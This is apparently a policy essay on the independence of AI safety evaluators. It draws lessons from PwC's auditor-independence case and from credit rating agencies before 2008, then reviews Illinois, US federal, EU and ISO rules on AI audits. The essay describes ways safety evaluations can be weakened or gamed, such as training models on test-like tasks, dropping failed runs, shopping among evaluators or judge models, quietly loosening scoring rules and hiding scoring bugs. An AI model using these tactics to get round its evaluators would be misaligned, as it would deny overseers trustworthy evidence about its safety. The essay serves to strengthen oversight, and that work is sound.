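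A second project involved upgrading the company's business software. PwC's internal independence reviewers objected because the company's internal auditors were going to contribute 1,000 hours, which made it look like a prohibited arrangement. Sprankle changed the description from consulting to audit work, and the reviewers approved it without asking why. The project couldn't have been part of that year's audit, because the company didn't plan to use the upgraded software until its 2016 financial year.

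PwC stopped this second project in late October 2014, after the PCAOB raised concerns about the first. On 13 November it still signed an audit report stating that it was independent. The SEC penalised PwC for putting itself in a position where investors couldn't rely on its independence. It didn't have to show that any number had changed, and it didn't find that the 2014 accounts were wrong. The company hadn't used the new compliance software to prepare them.

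The SEC also found that PwC had broken a disclosure rule on 19 projects for 15 clients between 2013 and 2016. An auditor must describe certain extra services to the client's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, and discuss how the work might affect the auditor's independence. For the compliance software, the only written description PwC gave the committee was the project's title.

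PwC agreed to pay over $7.9 million, made up of $3.8 million in disgorged earnings, about $0.6 million in interest and a $3.5 million penalty (SEC, 2019). Sprankle agreed to pay $25,000 and accepted a suspension from practising before the SEC, with a right to apply for reinstatement after four years. Neither admitted or denied the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Brandon Sprankle, CPA* (2019), he had also given a software sales representative confidential information about the client's finances while pursuing the project.

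An AI auditor would be in PwC's position if it sold a developer the software that writes its safety documentation. The auditor might then have to report that its own product discards failed runs. A ban on such sales would need to cover the same work under other names, since PwC's reviewers let its projects through because of a few words in a contract. Work described as "evaluation support", for example, could easily include choosing the developer's scoring rules. It took an outside inspector to flag the problem at PwC. An inspector of AI auditors would have less guidance because, Krywko reports, no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

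### Who pays AI evaluators, and whose software they use

AI evaluators get their money from several sources. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. A client considering buying an AI system has much less reason to want a flattering result than the company selling it. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (October 2026) described evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic and are paid by them. The Business Index is a business newsletter, so contracts or published accounts would be much better evidence.

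Readers of safety documentation often can't find out about these payments. A US public company must tell investors when its audit committee approves extra services from the auditor. The state AI laws require large developers to report how involved outside evaluators were in risk assessments, but not what they paid the evaluators or what other services they bought from them.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have other ties to them. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials point out that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited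 to evaluating models. METR also needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models and internal documents. A company that disliked a report could refuse access next time, which might hurt an evaluator as much as losing a fee.

Evaluators that are independent of one another may still use the same software. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, audited Claude Opus 4.8 with Petri, which Anthropic had created. Petri runs on Inspect, an open-source testing framework that the institute released in 2024. Open tools let outsiders inspect the code and compare results more easily. But an evaluator that keeps Petri's standard scenarios and scoring instructions will probably repeat any blind spots in them, whoever pays for the evaluation.

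Joint provision means selling a client both an assessment and other services or software. Gray Swan comes closest to this because it makes attack tools and also tested OpenAI's Astra. A reader would therefore want to know about any other business between the two companies, although these facts don't show that OpenAI bought the tools or that the prospect of sales affected Astra's results.

### The case for selling to developers

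An evaluator has a plausible financial reason to sell software. Testing advanced AI agents takes a lot of computing power, and the people who can do it well could earn high salaries at the companies they assess. Product sales could pay for tests that assessment fees alone would not cover. Donations can also bring controversy. Critics have attacked METR and other evaluators over their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Other ways of paying evaluators might ease the problem, but evaluators have to cover their costs in the meantime.

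Working closely with a developer can also give an auditor better access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

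Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people. He told Krywko that handing them a million documents is no more useful than handing them nothing. But he worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors can still have close access despite these concerns, because they can interview engineers for as long as necessary without sharing an office with them for a year.

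The third argument is that few organisations can build good tests for dangerous capabilities, and the best of them may also be the best assessors. Issuer A had received several competing bids to install its compliance software, so it could have hired someone else. A developer looking for help with biological weapons tests may have far fewer choices, so a ban on joint provision could harm it more.

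The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the evaluator sells. If it sells the developer the same tests it will later use in the assessment, the developer can retrain the model until it passes. Nostalgebraist raises this objection to in-house testing, and hiring an outside evaluator wouldn't solve the problem. An evaluator that sells documentation software will be reviewing its own product, and one that advises on safeguards will have to judge its own advice. A general training course for the developer's staff would create much less of a problem, though the evaluator would still want to keep the developer as a customer.

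Section 201 is a possible model for a middle course because it applies to each client separately. A firm can sell systems to one company and audit another. Accounting firms can turn down some work because there are thousands of public companies, but AI evaluators have far fewer potential clients. If there were six large developers, an evaluator that sold software to three of them could assess only the other three. An evaluator that couldn't afford to turn down that work could at least keep its assessment tests out of the products it sells, so that developers couldn't practise on them.

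## What credit rating agencies show about control of the scoring model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of debt chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated it, and the agencies gave them copies of the scoring software. Managers at the agencies sometimes delayed changes to a model for commercial reasons, and one agency often gave better ratings than its own model supported. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers could later check how much these practices distorted the ratings, but AI evaluation has no comparable record yet.

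### What a rating is and how a pool gets several

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a debt. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and lower grades to D for default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps, called notches. Moody's writes its top grade as Aaa, and its ratings also reflect how much investors would lose after a default.

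The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). An arranger, often an investment bank, makes a CDO by pooling hundreds of loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) uses the example of Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million deal from 2003 that consisted mainly of risky company loans with an average rating of BB−.

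| Layer | Rating | Size | Loses money once the pool has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | AAA | $236.25 million | $63.75 million |
| Class B | A | $21 million | $42.75 million |
| Class C | BBB | $15 million | $27.75 million |
| Class D | BB | $4.5 million | $23.25 million |
| Preference shares | None | $23.25 million | Nothing |

If the loans lost $30 million, the preference shares and class D would be worthless, class C would lose $2.25 million, and classes A and B would lose nothing. This ignores the interest on the loans, which gives some extra protection. So 79% of a pool of risky loans could carry the highest rating.

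Risky loans can reasonably support some AAA debt if they rarely default together. Take 100 loans that each have a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.2%. If all the loans default together or not at all, it is 10%. The amount of AAA debt the loans can support therefore depends largely on the assumed correlation between defaults, which nobody can observe directly.

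S&P's software, CDO Evaluator, simulated the pool many times. S&P's head of quantitative analytics wrote in GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator* that 500,000 runs were enough for most deals. The software then calculated the level of defaults that the pool had only a tiny chance of exceeding. For a AAA layer with a seven-year life, that chance was about 0.14%, in line with S&P's default rate for AAA company bonds. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, a typical AAA layer had to survive defaults on about 41% of the pool. Lenders usually recover part of a defaulted loan, so the losses would be below 41% of the pool.

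### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in a printed volume. No regulation required anyone to use the ratings, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they still moved bond yields, so investors evidently learned something from them.

When rating agencies sold their ratings to investors, one subscriber could pass them on to others who hadn't paid, as Financial History (2015) explains. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. This model, called issuer-pays, is the credit-rating version of auditee-pays. In 1975 the SEC tied broker-dealers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held, and created a category of recognised agencies whose ratings would count. Issuers that wanted to sell to regulated investors then needed a rating from one of a few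 firms. By June 2008, at least 44 SEC rules and forms used credit ratings.

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 is the closest thing to an experiment on how payment affects ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy can't explain the change.

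The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer probably paid a higher fee or because it had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one, since S&P may have been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after they started charging issuers. Both findings could be true, because the fees may have paid for better analysis while also creating pressure for generous ratings. It is hard to explain by better analysis alone why the increases were concentrated among bonds with larger conflicts, though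 an agency that learned more would probably also revise its ratings of riskier bonds the most.

### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer could ask several agencies for a rating and usually paid only for the ones it chose to publish. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, who summarise their 2009 model for the economics network CEPR, show that this selection biases published ratings even when every agency is honest.

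Suppose three agencies independently rate a bond that deserves an A. Each is equally likely to be one notch too low, exactly right, or one notch too high. There are 27 equally likely combinations. The best of the three ratings is a notch too high in 19 of them, right in seven, and a notch too low in one. If the issuer publishes only the best rating, the average error is

$$\frac{19 \times 1 + 7 \times 0 + 1 \times (-1)}{27} \approx 0.67 \text{ notches}$$

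If the bond is so complex that the agencies err by two notches instead of one, the bias doubles to about 1.33 notches. For a simple bond on which all three agree, the issuer gains nothing by shopping and may as well publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why the issuer-pays model did little visible harm for decades, then a lot once complex products became common. An issuer may prefer a more complex product because it produces a wider spread of ratings to choose from.

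Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had seen. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) therefore assume that some investors, but not all, take ratings at face value. In a simplified version of their model, half of all investments are good, and each of two agencies judges correctly 80% of the time. A trusting investor who sees one favourable rating thinks the investment has an 80% chance of being good. But if the issuer has hidden an unfavourable rating from the other agency, the two ratings cancel out and the true chance is 50%.

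In the full model, agencies can also inflate ratings deliberately, but they risk their reputations if the investment later defaults. Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies often produce a less efficient market than a monopoly, because the second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating. Ratings inflation is worse in a boom, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer, and for large or repeat customers. Such customers were important in practice. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

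Shopping doesn't explain everything that happened. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA layers of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. If shopping were the main problem, the layers with one rating should have done worse, since the missing rating might have been unfavourable. The agencies had also raised their ratings above their own models' results when the competitor used more lenient assumptions. Issuers had less need to hide a bad rating if the agency would improve it to keep their business.

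### Designing a deal to pass

S&P gave CDO Evaluator to arrangers for free, so they could see what ratings a deal was likely to get before submitting it. One output, "excess collateral", was the percentage of the pool that the arranger could remove, or would have to add, for a layer to have just enough support for its target rating. If the software reported 2% excess collateral on a $300 million pool, the arranger could take out $6 million of loans and keep the rating.

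An arranger could also exploit what the model left out. Suppose two loans have the same rating, type and maturity, but one pays 6% interest and the other pays 8% because lenders consider it riskier. If the model treats them as identical, the arranger will prefer the 8% loan, since it earns more without lowering the rating. An investor would then own a riskier pool than the model estimated. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), which examined the assets in 528 CDOs, found that securities in the CDOs did much worse than securities outside them with the same initial rating. One would expect this if arrangers chose assets this way, though they might also have been getting rid of assets they couldn't sell elsewhere.

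Many deals did have some margin. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample of CDOs made from company loans, the median AAA layer could survive defaults on 48.5% of the pool, against a requirement of about 41%. BBB layers had much less margin, at 28.2% against 26.2%. But the arrangers calculated the survivable default rates by simulating each deal's cash flows, so the margin depended partly on their assumptions too.

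There were also honest reasons to give customers the software. Arrangers could learn the requirements without a long negotiation, S&P could apply the same rules to everyone, and investors and academics could study the published assumptions. The agencies' mistake was to rely on a score that the arranger had already optimised, as if the arranger had designed the deal without seeing the software.

### Changing the model to keep customers

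Customers also had some influence over the software. According to the Justice Department, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a 2015 settlement with the US government and several states, and acknowledged how it had handled mortgage and CDO ratings from 2004 to 2007. The details are in the department's *Statement of Facts*.

When S&P was updating CDO Evaluator in 2004, the head of its global CDO group wanted the new version to raise the ratings of some investment-grade deals by two to three notches so that S&P could win more of that market. He wanted little effect on riskier deals, where S&P already did well. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he believed they would hurt S&P's market share. He also had staff test one set of default assumptions on customers, though S&P didn't adopt it.

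S&P planned to release a new version of its scoring model in July 2005. An investment bank that had seen it in advance complained that the existing version gave some pools of low-rated assets better results than Moody's or Fitch did, and that S&P would lose this advantage with the new one. An internal report then described the release as "toned down and slowed down", and S&P released the new version that December. Until then, deals made from those pools could keep getting the better results without anyone altering a rating.

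Moody's kept a change to one of its rating limits secret even though its software was public. According to the Justice Department's separate *Statement of Facts* about Moody's, the agency had published a table of the largest expected loss it would accept for each rating. In April 2004 an internal committee decided that the Aaa limit was too strict for one type of CDO. The committee had some grounds, since the limit was far more conservative than the historical default rates of Aaa companies, but the minutes also described the limit as "a serious business issue". The committee replaced it with the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and for Aa1, the next grade down.

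With invented limits, the effect is easy to see. If Moody's accepted a loss of 1 in 100,000 for Aaa and 10 in 100,000 for Aa1, the new limit would be

$$\sqrt{1 \times 10} \approx 3.2 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

The new limit was more than three times as lenient as the published one. Moody's built it into CDOROM, the rating software it made available to the public, and decided not to announce the change. An outside user could run the software and get the same rating as Moody's without noticing that the software no longer followed the published table. Many of the arrangers who designed the deals knew about the change, so they were better informed than many of the buyers.

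Moody's stopped using the looser limit in November 2008, after downgrading many CDOs. When it removed the limit from the software in 2010, it announced that Aaa results would be about half a notch more conservative, but didn't explain that the software had contained the looser limit since 2004.

### Ratings above the model's result

A rating committee could also depart from the model. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that the SEC examined the agencies in 2008 and found that they often made such "out of model" adjustments without fully disclosing their criteria.

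Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, measured the adjustments for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. For each CDO, they compared the share of the pool that the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share that actually got that rating. In the 2009 draft, the model allowed about 63% on average, and the agency added another 12 percentage points. The agency adjusted the share upwards in 84% of cases.

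The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals with the weakest model results. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the average share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest share, the agency made almost no adjustment. The final AAA shares therefore varied much less across deals than the model's results did.

An adjustment can make a rating more accurate if the committee knows something that the model leaves out, such as the manager's skill or an insurance policy on the deal. Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the committee's judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate. Griffin and Tang had no record of the committees' discussions, so they couldn't establish why the committees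 made the adjustments.

The agency also didn't apply its own standard for AAA ratings. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its standard for AA. Taking both problems into account, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA layer had only enough support for a BBB rating. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in the sample were still in place. The housing crash was a large cause of the downgrades, and the model underestimated the risk. But the agency would have rated less of this debt AAA if it had followed the model.

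### The coding error at Moody's

In September 2006 Moody's gave an Aaa rating to a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which used borrowed exposure to company debt to offer investors a high fixed return. Moody's had no model for CPDOs, so it wrote one. By the end of the year it had rated notes from 12 issuers.

In January 2007 an investment bank's model of a similar deal gave different results from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst in New York traced the difference to a coding error. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for 11 of the 12 issuers, whose notes had a combined face value of just under $1 billion. SEC (2010) describes the error as inadvertent, and what followed as a deliberate decision by senior staff.

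Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee had already written that they would rather minimise the effect on ratings than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". On 27 April the committee voted against downgrading the notes. The notes were performing well, so Moody's couldn't have justified a downgrade without announcing the error. The committee also worried about bad publicity in Europe, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and proving a competitor right.

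Two months later, Moody's applied to register with the SEC under a new law. Its application included a policy that it would never hold back from a rating action because of how it might affect Moody's. The executive who certified the application didn't know what the committee had done.

The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and blamed market conditions. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May. In July, Moody's admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three managers. The SEC declined to bring a fraud case because it wasn't sure it had jurisdiction over a committee that met in France and the UK.

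The bank's separate model exposed the bug because it gave the analyst a result to compare with Moody's. A user who ran another copy of Moody's code would have got the same wrong answer. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that a CPDO issuer asked Moody's to keep quiet about the bug. The committee was mainly protecting the agency's reputation, and it would have had the same motive if investors had paid the fees.

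### What the reforms changed

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three large agencies that issuers would pay upfront, regardless of the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer shop for a favorable one. They would therefore also require publication of every rating an agency produces. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, so someone would need to supervise its methods.

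The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the agencies to maintain and document internal controls over how they determine ratings, and made their boards responsible for overseeing those controls. It also required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. In August 2014 the SEC adopted further requirements on conflicts of interest and rating methods. Agencies must now attach a statement to each rating that other business activities didn't influence it. Such a statement can be wrong if the signer doesn't know all the relevant facts, as Moody's application in 2007 showed.

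In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have set up a board, under the SEC, to assign a rating agency to each new structured product. The issuer would still have paid, but it could not have chosen who gave the first rating. Section 939F of the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with a study and left the SEC to decide whether an assignment system was necessary. SEC staff recommended, in a December 2012 report, a public discussion instead of a particular system. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 and has not set up the board.

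Opponents had several objections. Investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating and rely on it even more. An agency sure of getting work would have less reason to improve. Assigning more work to the better agencies would require measuring accuracy, which is difficult when AAA debt should almost never default and a mistake may take years to appear. Random assignment would avoid this problem but send as much work to the worst agency as to the best. These are real difficulties, but they don't show that letting the issuer choose is better. Experiments with assigned auditors in other industries have since produced more direct evidence.

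The board would have made ratings shopping harder and weakened the pressure on agencies to please arrangers, but arrangers could still have designed deals around the published models, and a committee could still have hidden a bug.

Issuers still usually pay for their own ratings, and misconduct didn't end with the crisis. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle SEC charges, including that in 2011 it had described one method for rating commercial mortgage securities while using a looser one. The SEC caught this, which counts in favour of supervision, but Dodd-Frank's requirements for better controls hadn't prevented it.

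### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI safety documentation has no equivalent of a default. Griffin and Tang could show that the agency's adjustments were harmful because hundreds of deals were later downgraded. When a developer concludes that a model can't substantially help someone build a weapon, the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the conclusion was right, because an attack would be unlikely even if it were wrong. The developer may also have replaced the model or changed its safeguards within a few months. Some narrower claims are easier to check, such as how often a prompt injection succeeds. But for the most serious risks, a careless evaluator could keep a good reputation for a long time, so reputation will probably restrain evaluators less than it restrained rating agencies.

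There are also far fewer AI developers than bond issuers. Jiang and colleagues compared many bonds before and after a change in who paid. A similar study of AI evaluators would cover only a handful of companies, with different models and tests, and might never separate the effect of payment from other factors. Rating agencies also relied on a small number of powerful customers, since a dozen arrangers supplied most of the subprime mortgage business. But an evaluator that depends on one of six developers would be more exposed to pressure from its customer.

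Regulation made a good credit rating valuable in a way that a good system card isn't. Many investors couldn't buy a bond unless its rating was high enough. In a 2007 survey of 200 pension sponsors and investment managers in the US and Europe, 75% had minimum rating requirements. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure but don't set a score that a model must reach, so a developer can publish a bad result and still release the model. This reduces the pressure on evaluators for now. That pressure could increase if insurers or large customers required a particular result, or if they treated a finding of "substantially complied" in an Illinois audit as a pass mark.

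The size of the distortion in credit ratings therefore doesn't apply to AI evaluation. It is no reason to assume that paying an AI evaluator raises its scores by the equivalent of a fifth of a rating category, or that most good results are really mediocre.

The advantage of shopping for ratings does carry over to AI evaluation, because it requires only a noisy test and a choice of what to publish. A developer gets the same advantage as the bond issuer if it hires three evaluators and publishes one report, or runs a test with three judge models and reports the best score. AI tests are at least as noisy as ratings of complex CDOs, judging by how much the results in Slater and colleagues' experiments depended on the auditor model's background material. A developer should therefore disclose every evaluation it commissioned, including any it stopped early.

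Designing to the test is probably a bigger problem for AI than it was for credit ratings. An arranger could only choose among the loans on the market, but a developer can train its model directly on tasks that resemble the test.

AI assessment already involves departures from formal results. For example, Anthropic turned to a staff survey after Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark scores became inconclusive. Unlike the rating agency, Anthropic published both the scores and its reasons for looking beyond them, so readers could judge the decision for themselves. That matters more in AI assessment because no event like a default will show whether the judgment was right. A developer or vendor that loosens a scoring rule should likewise announce the change and rescore some older results under the new rule, so that readers don't take better scores from a looser rule as evidence of a safer model.

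The CPDO case is relevant to evaluators that take no money from developers. A government institute or a nonprofit would also be embarrassed to announce that a bug had made several dangerous models look safe, and it might reasonably fear that developers would use the mistake to discredit its other work. Changing how it is paid wouldn't remove the temptation to hide the bug. Requiring it to correct published results would help, and so would having another organisation score the raw logs with software it wrote itself.

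## What AI laws and standards say about independence and tools

No AI law yet requires a second organisation to routinely score a developer's raw logs. The rules mostly cover the assessor's ties to the developer, such as shares, fees and jobs, and include little about the software that produces the evidence. The main exception is a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the government to approve an assessor's methods and technology before licensing the assessor.

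### The Illinois audit

Under section 10(d) of the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. It can't hire an auditor if either party has "a financial interest in the other party". The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but a contract to supply software may not.

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million for the audit and $5 million a year for documentation software. The Act allows the audit fee even though it comes from the developer, so a court might decide that ordinary software sales aren't a financial interest either. The Act forbids the developer from making "any payment" depend on the audit's results, which would cover a software contract with such a term. But even without a written term, the developer can let the software contract lapse after a bad report, and the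 auditor knows this.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that a financial auditor can't sell to its client, and Illinois has no such list. Another phrase in section 10(d) might have a similar effect, because it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean an established body of rules, including rules on independence. But those rules are for audits of financial statements, and an auditor under section 10(d) doesn't have to be an accountant.

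The auditor must have experience "employing or contracting with" AI specialists but need not employ any itself, so an accounting firm could sign the report and hire an evaluator to do the technical work. The ban on financial interests covers only the developer and the auditor it retains, so it may not apply to an evaluator who holds shares in the developer. The audit report would have to disclose the conflicts of any personnel involved, but that duty applies to people, so the report might not mention the auditing firm's own software sales.

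The raw log could easily count as material that the auditor has a right to see, but the developer can restrict copying and insist on review at its premises. The list of permitted restrictions is open-ended, so the developer could probably also refuse to let the auditor connect a laptop to its systems. The auditor could instead install its own scoring program on a machine in the developer's building, run it on the full log, and leave with only the results. This arrangement would respect both sides' rights, but the Act neither requires nor forbids it, and section 10 has no procedure for settling a dispute about it. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should learn whether the auditor saw raw logs, but they might not learn that it asked to rescore them and the developer refused.

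Section 10(c)(3) requires machine-readable summaries but doesn't set a format for them. Two developers could each publish a "harmful output rate" field with the value 2.2%, even if one counted every attempt and the other counted only completed attempts. A computer would read both files and compare rates that measure different things. Separate fields for the denominator, the exclusions and the judge model would prevent this. Until somebody sets a common format, the developers and their software suppliers will decide which fields exist.

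The Act's rules on keeping evidence are also weak. A developer must retain the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but section 10 doesn't require anyone to keep the raw logs the auditor relied on.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. The bill covers the assessor's methods in much more detail than the state laws do. If enacted, it could also displace part of the Illinois Act, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal law that requires audits at least as strict as its own.

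The bill has two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual compliance audit. Section 4(c) copies much of the Illinois wording, including the undefined "financial interest" and the developer's right to restrict copying. The auditor would get somewhat better access than under the Illinois wording, because the bill adds "records, personnel, systems" to the materials the auditor can access. The right to see systems would give the auditor a better argument for running tests itself.

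The second check applies only to developers that have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by an official in the Commerce Department. It would judge whether a developer's risk framework and safeguards were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

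To get a licence, the organisation would submit a plan under section 3(c)(2) naming the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use, and the official would have to find every element adequate. The organisation could later lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. A government official would therefore examine the assessor's tools before anyone relied on them, which the PCAOB's rules don't require for financial auditors.

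However, the bill doesn't require an organisation to state who owns the technology. An organisation could list Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, in its plan and use it to assess OpenAI. The official could reject the plan, but no clause requires it. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules also cover any subcontractor that performs part of an assessment. A company that only licenses software to the assessor probably doesn't perform any part of the assessment, so the rules wouldn't cover its ties to the developer.

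The bill is stricter on money and staff. An applicant must report its sources of funding and revenue and show that it is independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", not only of the company it will assess. An organisation that sold documentation software to any AI developer would struggle to meet this test. Much of the existing field might struggle too, depending on how the regulations treat former AI company staff. The bill seems to allow for a shortage of verification organisations, because the duty to hire one begins only a year after the government has licensed one with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on the number of these organisations and any threats to their independence.

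Under the bill, the developer would still choose its assessor but would have less control over the findings. The assessor would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any material limits on its access. The official could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill doesn't require a different organisation or different software for this, so the extra assessment could repeat a bug in the original scoring code.

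Both the developer and the organisation would have to keep the "materials supporting the report" for five years. This is better than Illinois's approach, but it may not preserve the raw logs. If the assessor worked from the developer's summary, that summary is arguably the supporting material.

The bill's penalties for misleading transparency reports also do little about faulty tools, because they cover only inaccurate statements that a developer makes "knowingly". A developer that trusted a buggy tool would not be penalized.

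A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason to report problems. In return, the bill protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for wilful misconduct. A small nonprofit could hardly take the work without some protection, since a single claim might run to billions of dollars. But financial auditors are careful partly because investors can sue them. Without a similar threat, much would depend on whether the official was willing to revoke a licence when few other assessors could take over.

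### Europe's rules and the ISO standard

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, organisations that check some high-risk systems before companies can sell them. Article 31(4) requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and other operators with an economic interest in the system. Article 31(5) bars the body and its staff from designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems, and from any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. A notified body would probably break this rule if it sold its clients software for drafting their technical documentation, although the article doesn't mention software.

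Annex VII of the AI Act, which sets out how a notified body examines the documentation, comes closest to requiring the assessor to repeat tests itself (re-performance). The notified body must carry out adequate tests of its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. This condition is weak because the notified body has no reason to be dissatisfied if a tool drops failed runs without disclosing it. The procedure also covers few systems, since most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves.

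Models such as GPT-6 Astra come under separate EU rules for general-purpose AI. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The appendix covers who tests the model but doesn't restrict whose software the testers use.

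The Code also leaves a lot of room for argument about who is independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop that July on how independent and qualified evaluators should be under the Code. The Commission's AI Office has since presented a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. By then, developers had been signing the Code for about a year.

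ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds, which contains the main rules on impartiality. Clause 5.2.5 of the older standard forbids certifiers from providing consultancy on management systems, and the definition of consultancy includes preparing manuals or procedures. A certifier that sold software with ready-made AI policies would therefore risk breaking this rule, because the software would produce documents that the certifier had to check.

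The older standard also covers referrals, which the AI laws don't address. It lists paying commission for new clients as a threat to impartiality, and certifiers must identify such threats and reduce or eliminate them. Under clause 5.2.9, a certifier must act if a consultancy implies that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper with that certifier. A compliance vendor that writes its clients' policies and steers them to a "fast" partner closely resembles the consultancy in this clause, though the standard predates most of these vendors. The rules bind accredited certifiers, but a company can still buy a certificate from an unaccredited one.

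### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, but the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for later legislation.

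The companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Either would apparently satisfy the pledge, so a company could hire an evaluator to test its model without ever having an outsider check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

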